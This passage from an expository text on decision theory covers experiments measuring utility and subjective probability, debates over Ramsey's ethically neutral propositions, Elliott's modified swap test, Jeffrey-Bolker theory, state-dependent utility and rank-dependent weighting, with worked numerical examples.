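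Von Neumann and Morgenstern had written that a specific utility of gambling could not be formulated without contradiction within their theory. Royden and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining the term more broadly. For example, a woman might maximize expected utility, have a utility equal to the square root of money, and have no feelings about dice. She would find an even chance of 100 cents or nothing as good as 25 cents for certain, so by their definition this gamble has a utility of gambling of −25 cents. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less fits their hypothesis in this way.

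A person can satisfy the hypothesis without following expected utility theory. For example, someone who always feels sure of winning would value a gamble at its better prize. The measure therefore combines the pleasure of playing with the effects of a curved utility function and of hopeful or gloomy beliefs.

For each person, Royden and colleagues measured 27 gambles and drew a contour map showing how the utility of gambling varied with the average payoff and with the distance between the two prizes. They used the map to predict the choices from the other four sessions. Besides the eight sailors, they tested eight Stanford students, but left three of them out of the analysis because they always chose the higher actuarial value. The subject-by-subject figures in the technical report, Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1957), under the same title, give these totals:

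| Group | Basis of prediction | Right | Wrong | Ties | Share right, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sailors | With the utility of gambling | 545 | 314 | 37 | 63% |
| 8 sailors | Actuarial value only | 470 | 306 | 120 | 61% |
| 5 students | With the utility of gambling | 536 | 193 | 21 | 74% |
| 5 students | Actuarial value only | 534 | 157 | 59 | 77% |

Adding the utility of gambling improved the predictions for the sailors but made them worse for the students. Royden and colleagues found both differences statistically significant and suggested that a taste for gambling develops differently across cultural groups. With so few people this is only a guess, especially as the maps predicted less accurately than actuarial value for three of the sailors and more accurately for one of the students.

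The maps were also rough, since 27 measurements are few for a surface that varies in two directions. Royden and colleagues often struggled to draw contours that fitted all the measurements. The sailors' utilities from the Suppes and Walsh study predicted their choices better overall than the maps did, though again not for every sailor.

The maps show that few of these people consistently liked or consistently disliked gambling. The utility of gambling was positive everywhere for two students and negative everywhere for nobody. Six of the eight sailors had a high utility of gambling when the average payoff was a large loss and the prizes were moderately far apart, while four had a negative one when the average was near zero and the prizes were very far apart. This makes it harder to correct the 1954 results for a taste for gambling, because a correction that assumes a fixed utility of gambling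 would be wrong for most of these people.

One sailor was indifferent between losing 2 cents for certain and a gamble that would win him 4 cents or lose him 5 dollars. By the definition, his utility of gambling for this bet was 2.46 dollars. However, the experimenters had promised the men that they couldn't lose more than their 2-dollar credit, so he may not have taken the possible 5-dollar loss seriously.

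### Preference as a probability

In the threshold models, a person has fixed utilities and sometimes fails to act on them. Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak instead used the variation in people's choices to define utility. Their study began as a Cowles Foundation discussion paper, *Experimental Tests of Stochastic Decision Theory* (Marschak and Davidson, 1957), and appeared in a book on measurement in 1959.

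Davidson and Marschak write P(a,b) for the probability that a person chooses a when she must choose between a and b. Their definition of a utility function is that

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d).

If a person chooses a over b eight times in ten, and c over d six times in ten, the difference in utility is larger between a and b than between c and d. Since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century, psychologists had used the same idea to measure sensations by how often people notice a difference.

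The definition fails when a person always chooses the same option. It would imply that someone who always takes 6 cents over 5 cents, and always takes 5,000 dollars over nothing, values the two differences equally. Davidson and Marschak therefore limited the theory to options between which the person's choice varies.

In this theory, an event passes the swap test if, for any two prizes, the person chooses each of the swapped gambles half the time. These events give another way to compare differences in utility. By Ramsey's rule, the difference between a and b is at least as large as that between c and d if she chooses "a or d" at least as often as "b or c". If the theory is right, this method must give the same answer as comparing P(a,b) with P(c,d).

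The experiment tested simpler consequences of the theory. Suppose someone chooses a over b 60 percent of the time and b over c 70 percent of the time. The weak condition requires her to choose a over c at least half the time, and the strong condition requires at least 70 percent, the larger of the two figures. Davidson and Marschak tested both conditions for gambles and similar conditions for steps in utility, using choices between gambles to compare the steps.

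Davidson and Marschak made each offer only once. When offers were repeated in a pilot study, people nearly always gave the same answer again, apparently because they remembered it, so measuring these probabilities by repetition would have given almost all 0s and 1s. Davidson and Marschak instead looked for cycles, such as choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a. Two of the eight possible ways to answer three such questions are cycles, so someone choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

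Seventeen students from an elementary logic class each made 319 choices over three sessions. The choices included 76 sets of three for comparing gambles and 76 for comparing steps in utility. To calculate how many cycles to expect, Davidson and Marschak assumed that every combination of probabilities allowed by a condition was equally likely, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

| | Cycles in 76 sets |
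|---|---|
| Expected from random choice | 19 |
| Expected under the weak condition | 14.25 |
| Expected under the strong condition | 10.45 |
| Average for comparisons of gambles | 7.88 |
| Average for comparisons of steps in utility | 8.12 |

Every student had fewer than 19 cycles on both tests. Fifteen of the seventeen satisfied the strong condition for gambles, fifteen satisfied it for steps in utility, and thirteen satisfied it for both. Davidson and Marschak say that all seventeen satisfied the weak condition, but their stated rule required fewer than 17 cycles, and one student had exactly 17 in the comparisons of steps. The test for the weak condition was not very discriminating, since someone choosing at random would pass it about a quarter of the time.

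Cycles appeared in 20 percent of the sets in which the average payoffs in all three pairs differed by no more than half a cent, and in 9 percent of the other sets. They also became rarer with practice, falling from 13.4 percent of sets in the first session to 7.4 percent in the third. Davidson and Marschak suggest that the students had learned to choose more consistently. The students can't have been remembering particular answers, because no offer was repeated.

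A student could also avoid cycles by following a simple rule, such as always taking the gamble whose prizes are furthest apart. No student always followed such a rule, but some may have done so often enough to reduce the number of cycles. Davidson and Marschak therefore looked at the sets in which the first two answers made a cycle possible, and compared three ways of predicting the third answer. Predictions that the student would avoid a cycle were correct 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for predictions based on actuarial value and 69.0 percent for those based on the student's general preference for prizes that were close together or far apart.

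This is good evidence that the students had fairly stable preferences, but weaker evidence that they maximized expected utility. Anyone who ranks gambles consistently will avoid cycles among three gambles, whatever the ranking is based on.

### What held up from 1954

Subjects in all four studies, who included music students, sailors and logic students, again accepted the dice as fair, although the experimenters usually checked this with only a few offers. The result supports the 1954 team's claim to have found a practical event that people consider as likely as not, at least for small prizes.

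Later experiments supported the utility measurements less well. The cross-checks in 1954 had covered only a few sums of money in a single session. Later experimenters used measured utilities to predict choices on other days and with new combinations of prizes. About a third of the predictions for the music students and about two-fifths of those for the sailors were wrong. The music students' results also showed that utilities for other prizes can be less stable than utilities for small sums had seemed in the 1954 retests.

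The later studies also dropped the 1954 assumption that people always make the same choice between the same options. Davidson and Marschak's results suggest that a weaker assumption is reasonable, because most of their students' choices fitted a theory in which a person has only some probability of choosing one option over another. Davidson later drew general lessons from the difficulty of testing theories of decision.

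None of the four studies repeated the last step of Ramsey's method, so the bets on the four-sided die remained the only evidence that the method could measure degrees of belief other than one half.

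## Whether ethically neutral propositions exist

The Stanford team needed only a die that students didn't care about when a few cents were at stake. Ramsey's first axiom is much stronger. It says that there is a proposition, believed to degree 1/2, whose truth makes no difference to how much a person values any outcome. The rest of his method depends on this axiom, which Elliott thinks is untenable and Bradley thinks is a reasonable idealization.

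### Ramsey's definition and its atoms

Ramsey's definition rests on Wittgenstein's atomic propositions. An atomic proposition is ethically neutral for a person if she values equally any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true, and a complex proposition is neutral if all its atomic parts are. The definition applies only if we can take any possible world, change whether one atomic proposition is true, and get another possible world that is otherwise the same.

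Ramsey's definition of an ethically neutral proposition is hard to apply to a coin toss. If the coin had landed tails instead of heads, the metal would be in a different position, different light would reach the people watching, and they would remember something different. To apply the definition, we have to compare worlds that differ only in how the coin landed, but we don't know which of these other facts to hold fixed unless we can break the toss down into atomic propositions. Ramsey thought it was probably possible to restate the definition without Wittgenstein's theory of atomic propositions, but he left that to others.

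The definition also makes neutrality depend on wording. Elliott credits the philosopher Rachael Briggs with noticing that if P is neutral and Q is not, then "P, and either Q or not Q" isn't neutral, because it contains Q. Yet this longer statement is true in exactly the same worlds as P.

### Why Ramsey could not use complete worlds

Elliott finds it puzzling that Ramsey stopped treating outcomes as complete possible worlds. Suppose A is a world in which P is true and B is a world in which P is false. In the gamble "A if P, B if not", the utilities u(A) and u(B) already reflect whether P is true, so we can use them to calculate the gamble's expected utility even if the person cares a great deal about P. If Ramsey had used only gambles like this, he would not have needed ethically neutral propositions.

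The swap test ruled this out, because it also needs "B if P, A if not", which is impossible if P is false in B. Ramsey therefore had to use outcomes that leave open whether P is true. But then P may affect how much the person wants those outcomes, so he had to assume that P is ethically neutral.

Elliott shows that Ramsey's definition of equal differences has a similar problem. Let A and B be worlds in which P is true and C a world in which P is false, and suppose B and C are equally good. The difference between A and B then equals the difference between A and C. By Ramsey's definition, the person should be indifferent between "A if P, C if not" and "B if P, A if not". The second gamble offers A, in which P is true, on condition that P is false. If i is the value of this impossible result and P has a probability of one half, then

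½u(A) + ½u(C) = ½u(B) + ½i.

Since u(B) = u(C), i must equal u(A). But we could repeat the argument with a better or worse world in place of A, and i would have to equal the value of that world too.

Ramsey could avoid this by allowing someone to prefer one impossible thing to another, such as being a married bachelor to being a square circle. Otherwise, for every outcome he needs an ethically neutral proposition that is believed to degree 1/2 and whose truth the outcome leaves open. His first axiom guarantees only one ethically neutral proposition believed to that degree.

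### Betting on Dan Quayle's hair

In 1998 the philosopher Howard Sobel argued that almost nothing is ethically neutral for anyone. His example was the proposition that Dan Quayle, a former vice-president of the United States, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care whether this was true, but he would care in a world where he had bet money on it. Since people can bet on any proposition, he concluded that no atomic proposition is ethically neutral for any of us.

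Elliott replies that the two worlds we compare must be the same in every other respect, including what the bet pays. If Sobel receives 100 dollars in the world where the number is even, he also receives 100 dollars in the world where it is odd, perhaps because the bookmaker has miscounted. He therefore has no financial reason to prefer either world.

This reply works for the money at stake, but some people also like to be right. Whether Sobel was right follows from what he bet and how many hairs there are, so we can't hold it fixed while we change the number of hairs. If he cares about being right for its own sake, the proposition isn't neutral for him.

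The reply also assumes that outcomes are detailed enough to specify what every bet pays, but laboratory prizes are much less detailed. Suppose a Stanford student has a private bet with a friend that pays 10 cents if the die lands on ZOJ. The prize "6 cents" doesn't specify whether he wins this bet, so he will value it differently depending on how the die lands. If he is cautious about money, he will prefer to have the larger of the experimenter's prizes on ZEJ, to balance his winnings. An observer who didn't know about the bet might conclude that he thought ZEJ more likely. Such bets were unlikely at Stanford because the team had made the dice for the experiment, but they would be more likely with an election or a football match.

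### A definition without atoms

Bradley avoids atomic propositions by defining P as ethically neutral for a person if, for every proposition Q, she is indifferent between Q, "P and Q" and "not-P and Q". For example, if P is that a coin lands heads and Q is that there are dogs, she presumably doesn't care whether the coin lands heads in a world with dogs.

Bradley deliberately limits the definition of ethical neutrality to propositions, excluding gambles. If someone wants A and has been promised "A if P", the truth of P affects how she feels about the promise, since it determines whether she gets A. Bradley concedes that no proposition is neutral towards gambles of this kind.

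Elliott objects that an ordinary proposition can have the same effect as a gamble. He takes Q to be this:

- either the coin lands heads and I receive 100,000 dollars, or it doesn't land heads and I get kicked in the shins

Q is compatible with heads and with tails. But "heads and Q" means that the coin lands heads and I receive 100,000 dollars, while "tails and Q" means that it lands tails and I get kicked. Almost nobody is indifferent between these. We can construct a similar Q for any proposition that might be either true or false, so no such proposition satisfies Bradley's definition.

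Bradley might reply, as he does to the general doubt about neutrality, that some propositions are clearly good approximations to neutral ones. But this reply fails for Elliott's example, because the coin isn't even close to neutral when the difference is between 100,000 dollars and a kick, and we can make the difference as large as we like.

Elliott's own definition, which requires indifference only towards outcomes that can serve as prizes, avoids this example if the outcomes are specific enough. He still thinks Ramsey gives no good reason to believe that any proposition is neutral even in this sense. Rationality doesn't require any proposition to be neutral, and the existence of neutral propositions doesn't follow from the assumption that people maximize expected utility. Their possible absence is a particular problem for anyone who uses Ramsey's method to define what a degree of belief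 is, since by that definition a person who cared at least a little about everything would have no degrees of belief.

### Neutrality for a few prizes

Elliott says that Davidson and Suppes's 1956 theory and the 1957 book inherit these problems. He is right about any claim that the event makes no difference to anything a person might want, but the experiment needed a much weaker assumption. Its prizes were small sums of money, so the die only had to make no difference to how much the student wanted those sums. Elliott's either-or proposition corresponds to one of the experiment's gambles, which pay one sum if the die shows ZOJ and another if it shows ZEJ. None of the prizes was a gamble.

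Sobel proposed a similar weakening of Ramsey's theory. He required that for any four worlds there be some half-believed proposition that is neutral towards those four, rather than one proposition that is neutral towards everything. Four is enough because a comparison of two differences in utility involves at most four outcomes. Sobel's definition of this limited neutrality still relied on atomic propositions, but an experimenter with four sums of money doesn't need any. He can look for an event that the student doesn't care about when those sums are at stake, and try another if the student favours one side, as the Stanford team did when the coin failed. Whether a successful swap test is enough to establish neutrality is a separate question.

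For a small set of prizes, then, Bradley's claim about good approximations is plausible. He also thinks Ramsey's assumption is modest compared with Savage's. Savage's theory requires each outcome to be just as desirable in one state of the world as in any other, so a person would have to want hot chocolate as much on a hot summer's day as on a cold evening. Ramsey requires this independence only for a few propositions, such as the one about the coin.

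Savage's theory also needs constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state of the world, even in states where that outcome is impossible. Elliott thinks Ramsey's theory avoids this problem if it uses only possible gambles.

### Choosing as if the gambles were real

Jeffrey's objection to Ramsey, that convincing someone we can control the weather would change the beliefs we want to measure, would apply even if every proposition were neutral. Bradley's reply, that she can choose as if the gambles were available, becomes clearer when he distinguishes three ways to measure beliefs and desires:

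- The person looks inward and reports how strong her beliefs and desires are.
- An observer records what she chooses and calculates her beliefs and desires from that.
- An observer asks which possibilities she would prefer to be true, and calculates from her answers.

Ramsey rejected the first method. The second doesn't require the person to reflect at all, and Bradley says it applies as well to earthworms as to philosophers. He recommends the third, which requires language and some self-awareness.

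Elliott adds that we may have to tell the person to keep her other beliefs fixed while she imagines the options, which could be difficult. If she imagines that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, she has to set aside most of what she knows about weather while still using her actual opinion about the coin. She also can't imagine a possible world in complete detail, although Ramsey's outcomes are nearly that specific. Elliott mentions that one might excuse this as a harmless idealization.

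The Stanford experiment used the second method, with prizes that the experimenter could deliver, so Jeffrey's objection hardly applies to it. Ramsey's milder worry, that an offer may change someone's opinion, still applies. For example, a student might wonder why the experimenter keeps offering the larger prize on the same syllable. The team announced the syllables only after the student had chosen, which would have helped to prevent this.

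### Elliott's theorem

Elliott's own solution is to change the swap test. Ramsey gives the person the same two outcomes in both gambles, but Elliott replaces each swapped outcome with a different one that the person values equally. Each outcome can then already include the truth or falsity of P.

For example, the woman half believed P, that puppies spread disease but kittens do not, yet she failed the ordinary swap test. A puppy was worth only 2 to her if P was true, and a kitten was worth 6 either way.

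Now suppose that having a goldfish when puppies are safe is worth 2 to her, the same as having a puppy when puppies spread disease. We replace the puppy in the second gamble with the goldfish and offer her these:

- a puppy if P, a kitten if not
- a kitten if P, a goldfish if not

If p is her degree of belief in P, the first gamble is worth 2p + 6(1 − p) and the second is worth 6p + 2(1 − p). These are equal only if p is one half. The test gives the right answer even though P makes a large difference to how much she wants a puppy.

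Let A and A\* be equally good, let B and B\* be equally good, and let A be better or worse than B. Suppose also that P is true in A and B\* and false in B and A\*. Elliott defines P as half-believed if the person is indifferent between "A if P, B if not" and "B\* if P, A\* if not". The algebra is then the same as for Ramsey's test.

He changes the definition of differences in the same way. The difference between A and B is at least as large as the difference between C and D if the person likes "A if P, D if not" at least as much as "B if Q, C if not". Here P and Q may be any half-believed propositions, and we can replace any of the four outcomes with an equally good one to make the gambles possible.

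The theorem has nine conditions:

1. The gambles are exactly the possible ones, in which P is true in the first outcome and false in the second.
2. For any two worlds, there is a half-believed proposition that is true in some world as good as the first and false in some world as good as the second.
3. The person can rank all worlds and gambles consistently, with ties allowed.
4. If two gambles on half-believed propositions have equally good pairs of outcomes, the gambles are equally good.
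5. If one difference in value is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third.
6. For any three worlds there is a fourth that completes a pair of equal differences.
7. If a sequence of worlds rises or falls in equal steps and stays within bounds, it has a finite number of steps.
8. A gamble is never better than the better of its outcomes or worse than the worse of them.
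9. For every gamble there is a world that is exactly as good.

Elliott proves that anyone who satisfies these conditions has utilities on an interval scale. He then gets degrees of belief by adding Ramsey's requirement that the ratio formula give the same value whichever outcomes we use.

The resulting degrees of belief needn't obey the laws of probability. A person could satisfy all these conditions and still believe "rain and wind" more strongly than "rain". The Stanford theory ruled this out and also required the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Elliott can obtain each of these properties by adding a condition. Making probabilities additive takes considerably more, and is hard to do without either assuming additivity directly or using gambles with more than two prizes.

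He regards this flexibility as an advantage, because ordinary people's beliefs probably don't obey the laws of probability, and a method for measuring them shouldn't assume that they do. Ramsey would have considered it a serious drawback, because he wanted to show that anyone whose beliefs his method could measure would obey those laws.

### What the theorem costs

The second condition replaces Ramsey's neutral proposition, and Elliott expects it to be contentious. It implies that for every world, another is exactly as good but differs on some half-believed proposition. To make this plausible, he describes a world much like ours in which someone far away once tossed a coin and it landed heads. Nobody bet on the toss or paid attention to it, and it had no significant effect on history. An otherwise identical world where the coin landed tails would be just as good to most people.

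This argument relies on the same intuition that makes a coin seem neutral in the first place, that some coin tosses don't matter to us. But Elliott only needs there to be enough worlds in which the toss doesn't matter. It may matter enormously in other worlds, including those in which someone has bet on it, so Sobel's objection doesn't undermine the theorem.

Elliott concedes that for some worlds there may be no other world equally good, or that all the worlds as good as a given one may agree on every half-believed proposition. Some differences in utility would then be undefined. He thinks one could probably prove a weaker theorem that leaves some utilities and probabilities unspecified, or specifies them only within a range.

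Other idealizations of Ramsey's remain. The person must have preferences among infinitely many options, each too detailed for anyone to imagine. She must recognize every logical equivalence between an outcome and a longer description of it. Her preferences would probably change before we could find them all out. Elliott says Davidson and Suppes developed their finite theory partly to deal with this problem.

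The theorem is also harder to apply in a laboratory than Ramsey's original test. Before the experimenter can offer the two gambles, he has to know that a puppy in a world where puppies spread disease is as good to the woman as a goldfish in a world where they don't. He can't discover this by letting her choose between them, because he can't control whether puppies spread disease. With a die, he would have to offer a choice between "6 cents and the die lands on ZOJ" and "5 cents and the die lands on ZEJ", and then make the die land as she chose. He can still ask her which she would prefer, but her answers would be hypothetical, as in Bradley's third method. Elliott's theorem therefore removes a weakness in the theory, but an experimenter who has found an event that people don't care about has little reason to give up Ramsey's test.

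The theorem has drawn few citations, with five listed for Elliott's article on the Australian National University's research portal. In his 2024 book, Elliott still prefers to explain degrees of belief through choices and desires, and uses Ramsey's theory as his main example. The book also distinguishes measurement as a practical procedure from measurement as an explanation of what the numbers represent. Most objections to neutrality concern the second.

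### Preferences without gambles

Jeffrey responded to the problem of impossible gambles by building a theory without gambles. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem in the 1960s. The theory starts from a person's preferences among propositions, which we can think of as preferences about news. For example, she might prefer learning that she has won a week in Rome to learning that she has won one in Vienna.

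The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Z can't both be true, then

u(X or Z) = [p(X) × u(X) + p(Z) × u(Z)] / [p(X) + p(Z)].

A neutral proposition is not needed here, because the desirability of any proposition already reflects its being true. "I go swimming" and "I go swimming in cold weather" are different propositions with different desirabilities.

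The theory has its own test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the woman would be equally pleased to win a week in Vienna or a week in Prague, and would be more pleased to win a week in Rome. We ask her which would be better news:

- you have won either Vienna or Rome
- you have won either Prague or Rome

If she thinks Vienna is more likely than Prague, the first is worse news, because it leaves less chance of Rome. If she is indifferent, she thinks Vienna and Prague are equally likely.

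This test works only for propositions that are equally desirable. To compare the probabilities of propositions that differ in desirability, we need to know how much of her preference comes from belief and how much from desire, and in general the Jeffrey-Bolker theory can't tell us. Suppose a letter will bring her good news, no news or bad news. Here are two descriptions of her state of mind:

| Proposition | Probability (first description) | Utility (first description) | Probability (second description) | Utility (second description) |
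|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| No news | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad news | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Good news or no news | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Good news or bad news | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No news or bad news | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |

In the second description, she thinks bad news is half as likely but twice as bad. Both descriptions rank all six propositions in the same order, so we can't tell from her preferences which is correct. To get the second from the first, we multiplied each probability by 1 + u/2, where u is the utility in the first description, and divided each utility by the same factor. This is a fractional linear transformation. In Ramsey's theory, only the zero and unit of the utility scale can change, and the probabilities can't change at all. Elliott counts this as a major advantage of Ramsey's approach.

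The probabilities are unique, however, if there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be. The multiplier has to be positive for every proposition, because probabilities can't be negative, and without those limits any multiplier that varies with utility will be negative for some propositions. But it is a strong assumption that a person's desires have no limit in either direction.

Ramsey's gambles avoid the ambiguity because they let us attach the same prize to different events. We could offer the woman a week in Rome if the letter brings bad news, and compare this with a week in Rome if it brings good news. In Jeffrey's theory, bad news comes only with its own consequences, so we can't vary the prize while holding the event fixed.

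Another way to fix the probabilities is to ask the agent which of two propositions she thinks more likely, and use her answers as evidence alongside her preferences. Elliott points out that this would make much of Ramsey's method redundant. If her judgements of likelihood were orderly enough, we could calculate her degrees of belief from them alone.

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) instead combines the two approaches. Its theory uses preferences among both ordinary propositions, as Jeffrey's does, and conditional ones such as "sun if the coin lands heads, snow if it lands tails". Bradley derives the main claims of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey from it as special cases. But because the theory brings back conditional options, the person must again be able to say what she would prefer if a coin could decide the weather.

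## What the swap test cannot detect

The Stanford team accepted a die as ethically neutral, with a subjective probability of one half, once a student had shown that he didn't mind swapping two unequal prizes between the syllables on its faces. The experimenter can still misjudge someone who passes this test. If money is worth more to her when one of the events happens, he may get her degree of belief wrong. If she gives too little weight to the better prize in every gamble, he will get her utilities wrong.

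### Bonuses and multipliers

Suppose a woman cares whether an event E happens. Write p for her degree of belief in E, u_E(x) for the utility of a prize x when E happens, and u_N(x) for its utility when E doesn't happen. She is indifferent to swapping the prizes x and y if

p × u_E(x) + (1 − p) × u_N(y) = p × u_E(y) + (1 − p) × u_N(x).

Collecting the terms for each event gives

p × [u_E(x) − u_E(y)] = (1 − p) × [u_N(x) − u_N(y)].

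The test depends only on how much better x is than y under each event. If E simply pleases her, it adds the same utility to every prize, which cancels out of the difference. E is then not ethically neutral for her, but if she passes the test, she still assigns it a probability of one half. A student who liked the look of the syllable ZOJ would not have harmed the experiment unless he also enjoyed winning on it.

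Now suppose that every prize is worth twice as much to her when E happens, so that u_E(x) = 2u(x) and u_N(x) = u(x). The equation becomes

2p × [u(x) − u(y)] = (1 − p) × [u(x) − u(y)],

which gives 2p = 1 − p, so p is one third. A woman who believes E to degree one third therefore passes the swap test with every pair of prizes, and the experimenter records a degree of belief of one half.

Her utility scale survives the mistake. If she is indifferent between "A if E, D if not" and "B if E, C if not", then

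⅓ × 2u(A) + ⅔ × u(D) = ⅓ × 2u(B) + ⅔ × u(C).

The doubled utility makes up for the lower probability, so every term has the coefficient ⅔ and u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), as Ramsey's rule requires. The experimenter can use E to measure her utilities without error, even though he is wrong about what she believes.

The same problem can affect measurements of other beliefs. A Stanford student might have thought that the four-sided die had a one-in-four chance of landing on ZEJ, but valued money only three-quarters as much when it did. All three of the team's tests would then have given him a subjective probability of 0.2, so their agreement would not have revealed the problem. There is no reason to think that the die affected anyone's use for money in this way, but the problem is more serious with events that change people's lives.

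### Betting on an operation

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in correspondence with Savage. Their letters, including Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, appeared in a 1987 book by the economist Jacques Drèze. Aumann's example was a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. We offer him bets to try to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

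Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways in which his wife's death might change what money is worth to him. In each case, winning x dollars has a utility of x if she survives:

| Utility of winning x dollars if she dies | His degree of belief that she will survive | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √x, because he becomes cautious | 1/2 | No consistent degree of belief |
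| −x, because he gives up worldly things | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| The same for every x, because nothing matters to him any more | 1/2 | She is certain to survive |
| x/2, because he enjoys everything less | 1/2 | She has a two-in-three chance of surviving |

The cautious husband would rather have a 100-dollar prize on her survival, where it adds 50 to his expected utility, than on her death, where it adds 5. But he would rather have a 25-cent prize on her death, where it adds 0.25 instead of 0.125. With a one-dollar prize, he would pass the swap test. An experimenter can therefore detect his preference by repeating the test with different prizes, so it is better not to rely on a single pair.

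Savage's theory excludes the first two husbands because each violates one of its axioms. The cautious husband violates the axiom that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events a person prefers to bet on. The man who gives up worldly things violates the axiom that a person who prefers one outcome to another also prefers it on the supposition that a given event happens, unless they treat that event as irrelevant to all their choices. The last two husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but his method still gives the wrong probabilities for them.

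The last husband fails the swap test if he thinks his wife is equally likely to survive or die, because he would rather win the money if she survives. He would pass if he thought she had a one-in-three chance of surviving. A prize of x dollars paid only if she survives would then be worth ⅓ × x to him, and the same prize paid only if she dies would be worth ⅔ × x/2, which is also x/3.

### One set of choices and many beliefs

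This isn't a peculiarity of doubling and halving. Suppose someone's choices fit a degree of belief p in E and a utility function u that is the same whether or not E happens. Pick any other number q strictly between 0 and 1. The same choices fit a degree of belief q in E together with these utilities:

- u_E(x) = (p/q) × u(x)
- u_N(x) = ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) × u(x)

When we calculate an expected utility, q cancels out, and each gamble has the same value as before. If p is one half and q is one third, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.75, which makes every prize worth twice as much when E happens. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses this case to show that an event can pass every swap test and still have a probability other than one half. ("State-dependent" is the usual term in the literature for utility that depends on the event.)

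Baccelli illustrates the case with a currency example from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a woman believes E to degree one half, and a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not E happens. A euro will be worth one dollar if E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. If we offer her prizes in dollars, she passes the swap test. If we offer them in euros, she prefers the larger prize on not-E, and we calculate that she believes E to degree one third. Her choices are consistent in either currency. To know which answer to trust, we have to know which currency keeps its value for her, and we can't learn that from her bets.

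Savage avoids the difficulty by using his constant acts to give each outcome a single utility that applies under every event. With this requirement, only one set of probabilities fits the person's choices. But the axioms guarantee only that we can describe her with such a utility function, not that the description is true. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, the economist Edi Karni calls the requirement a convention that has no consequences for choice.

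In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Aumann published a simpler theory in which the prizes can be lotteries with known odds. To measure a belief in E, we find the known chance of winning a prize that is exactly as good as winning it if E happens. It may seem that comparing E with a roulette wheel should settle how likely the person thinks E is, but it gives the wrong answer for the woman who believes E to degree one third and values prizes twice as much when it happens. Let the prize have a utility of 1 when E doesn't happen and 2 when it does. Winning it on E is worth ⅓ × 2, or ⅔. A lottery that pays it with a chance of r, whether or not E happens, is worth

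r × (⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1) = r × 4/3.

These are equal when r is one half. The lottery doesn't help, because its prize is also worth twice as much when E happens.

Anscombe and Aumann assume that a person ranks lotteries the same way under every event. This rules out a husband who would take fewer risks if his wife died, but it still allows all of a person's utilities to be twice as large under one event as under another, because doubling them leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Their theory treats any such difference in the size of the utility units as a difference in probability.

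Ramsey's definition of neutrality excludes the woman with the multiplier, but passing the swap test doesn't show that E is neutral in this sense. Asking her whether she cares about E may not help either. If her present situation has a utility of zero whether or not E happens, she can truthfully answer that she doesn't mind either way, and still value any winnings twice as much when E happens. Baccelli concludes that Ramsey's approach doesn't solve the problem, because it has to assume there is no such effect.

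### Evidence other than choices

Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that when utility depends on the event, more than one set of probabilities will fit a person's preferences. They give axioms for this case within Savage's framework and offer economic reasons for choosing one of the sets as the person's subjective probabilities. The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* suggests using hypothetical preferences instead when a person can't influence which event happens. Baccelli (2015) argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

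The missing information is how prizes under one event compare with prizes under the other. Elliott's version of Ramsey's test uses exactly such comparisons. Suppose the woman's utility is x for winning x dollars when E doesn't happen and 2x when it does. She would then find these outcomes equally good:

- 4 dollars with E happening, and 8 dollars with E not happening
- 2 dollars with E happening, and 4 dollars with E not happening

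If she half believed E, she would be indifferent between getting 4 dollars whatever happens and getting 2 dollars if E happens and 8 if it doesn't. With her actual degree of belief of one third, the first option is worth ⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 4, or about 5.33, and the second option is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 8, or about 6.67. She chooses the second, so Elliott's test correctly shows that she doesn't half believe E.

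However, as with the puppy and the goldfish, we can only ask her whether 4 dollars with E is as good as 8 dollars without it. Such questions may be hard to answer. For example, someone whose wife is about to have an operation may find it hard to say how much he would enjoy money if she died.

### Giving the better prize less weight

The second kind of person values prizes in the same way whatever happens, but doesn't maximize expected utility. When she considers a gamble on a half-believed event, she gives the better prize a weight of 0.4 and the worse prize a weight of 0.6. She doesn't think the worse prize more likely. She just lets it count for more. The value of "x or y" to her, where x is the better prize, is

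0.4 × u(x) + 0.6 × u(y).

The economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler developed theories of this kind, called rank-dependent utility, in the 1980s. In these theories, the weight of a prize depends on its rank among the prizes in the gamble. An older idea was to weight each probability regardless of rank, but this leads to absurd choices. If someone gave every even chance a weight of 0.4 and had linear utility, a gamble paying either $10 or $9.99 would be worth about $8 to her, so she would prefer $9 for certain to a gamble that pays at least $9.99. Weights that depend on rank can always add up to 1, which prevents this.

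She passes every swap test, because swapping the prizes doesn't change which of them is better. The experimenter is right to conclude that she finds the two events equally likely, but wrong to give each prize a weight of one half when he calculates her utilities.

We can work out what would have happened if she had taken part in the Stanford experiment. The team fixed a, a loss of 4 cents, at −1, and b, a win of 6 cents, at 1. They then found the other four sums from these indifferences:

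| She is indifferent between | Equation with her weights | Actual utility | Utility the team would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b or c" and a for certain | 0.4 + 0.6u(c) = −1 | u(c) = −2.33 | −3 |
| "b or a" and "d or c" | −0.2 = 0.4u(d) − 1.4 | u(d) = 3 | 3 |
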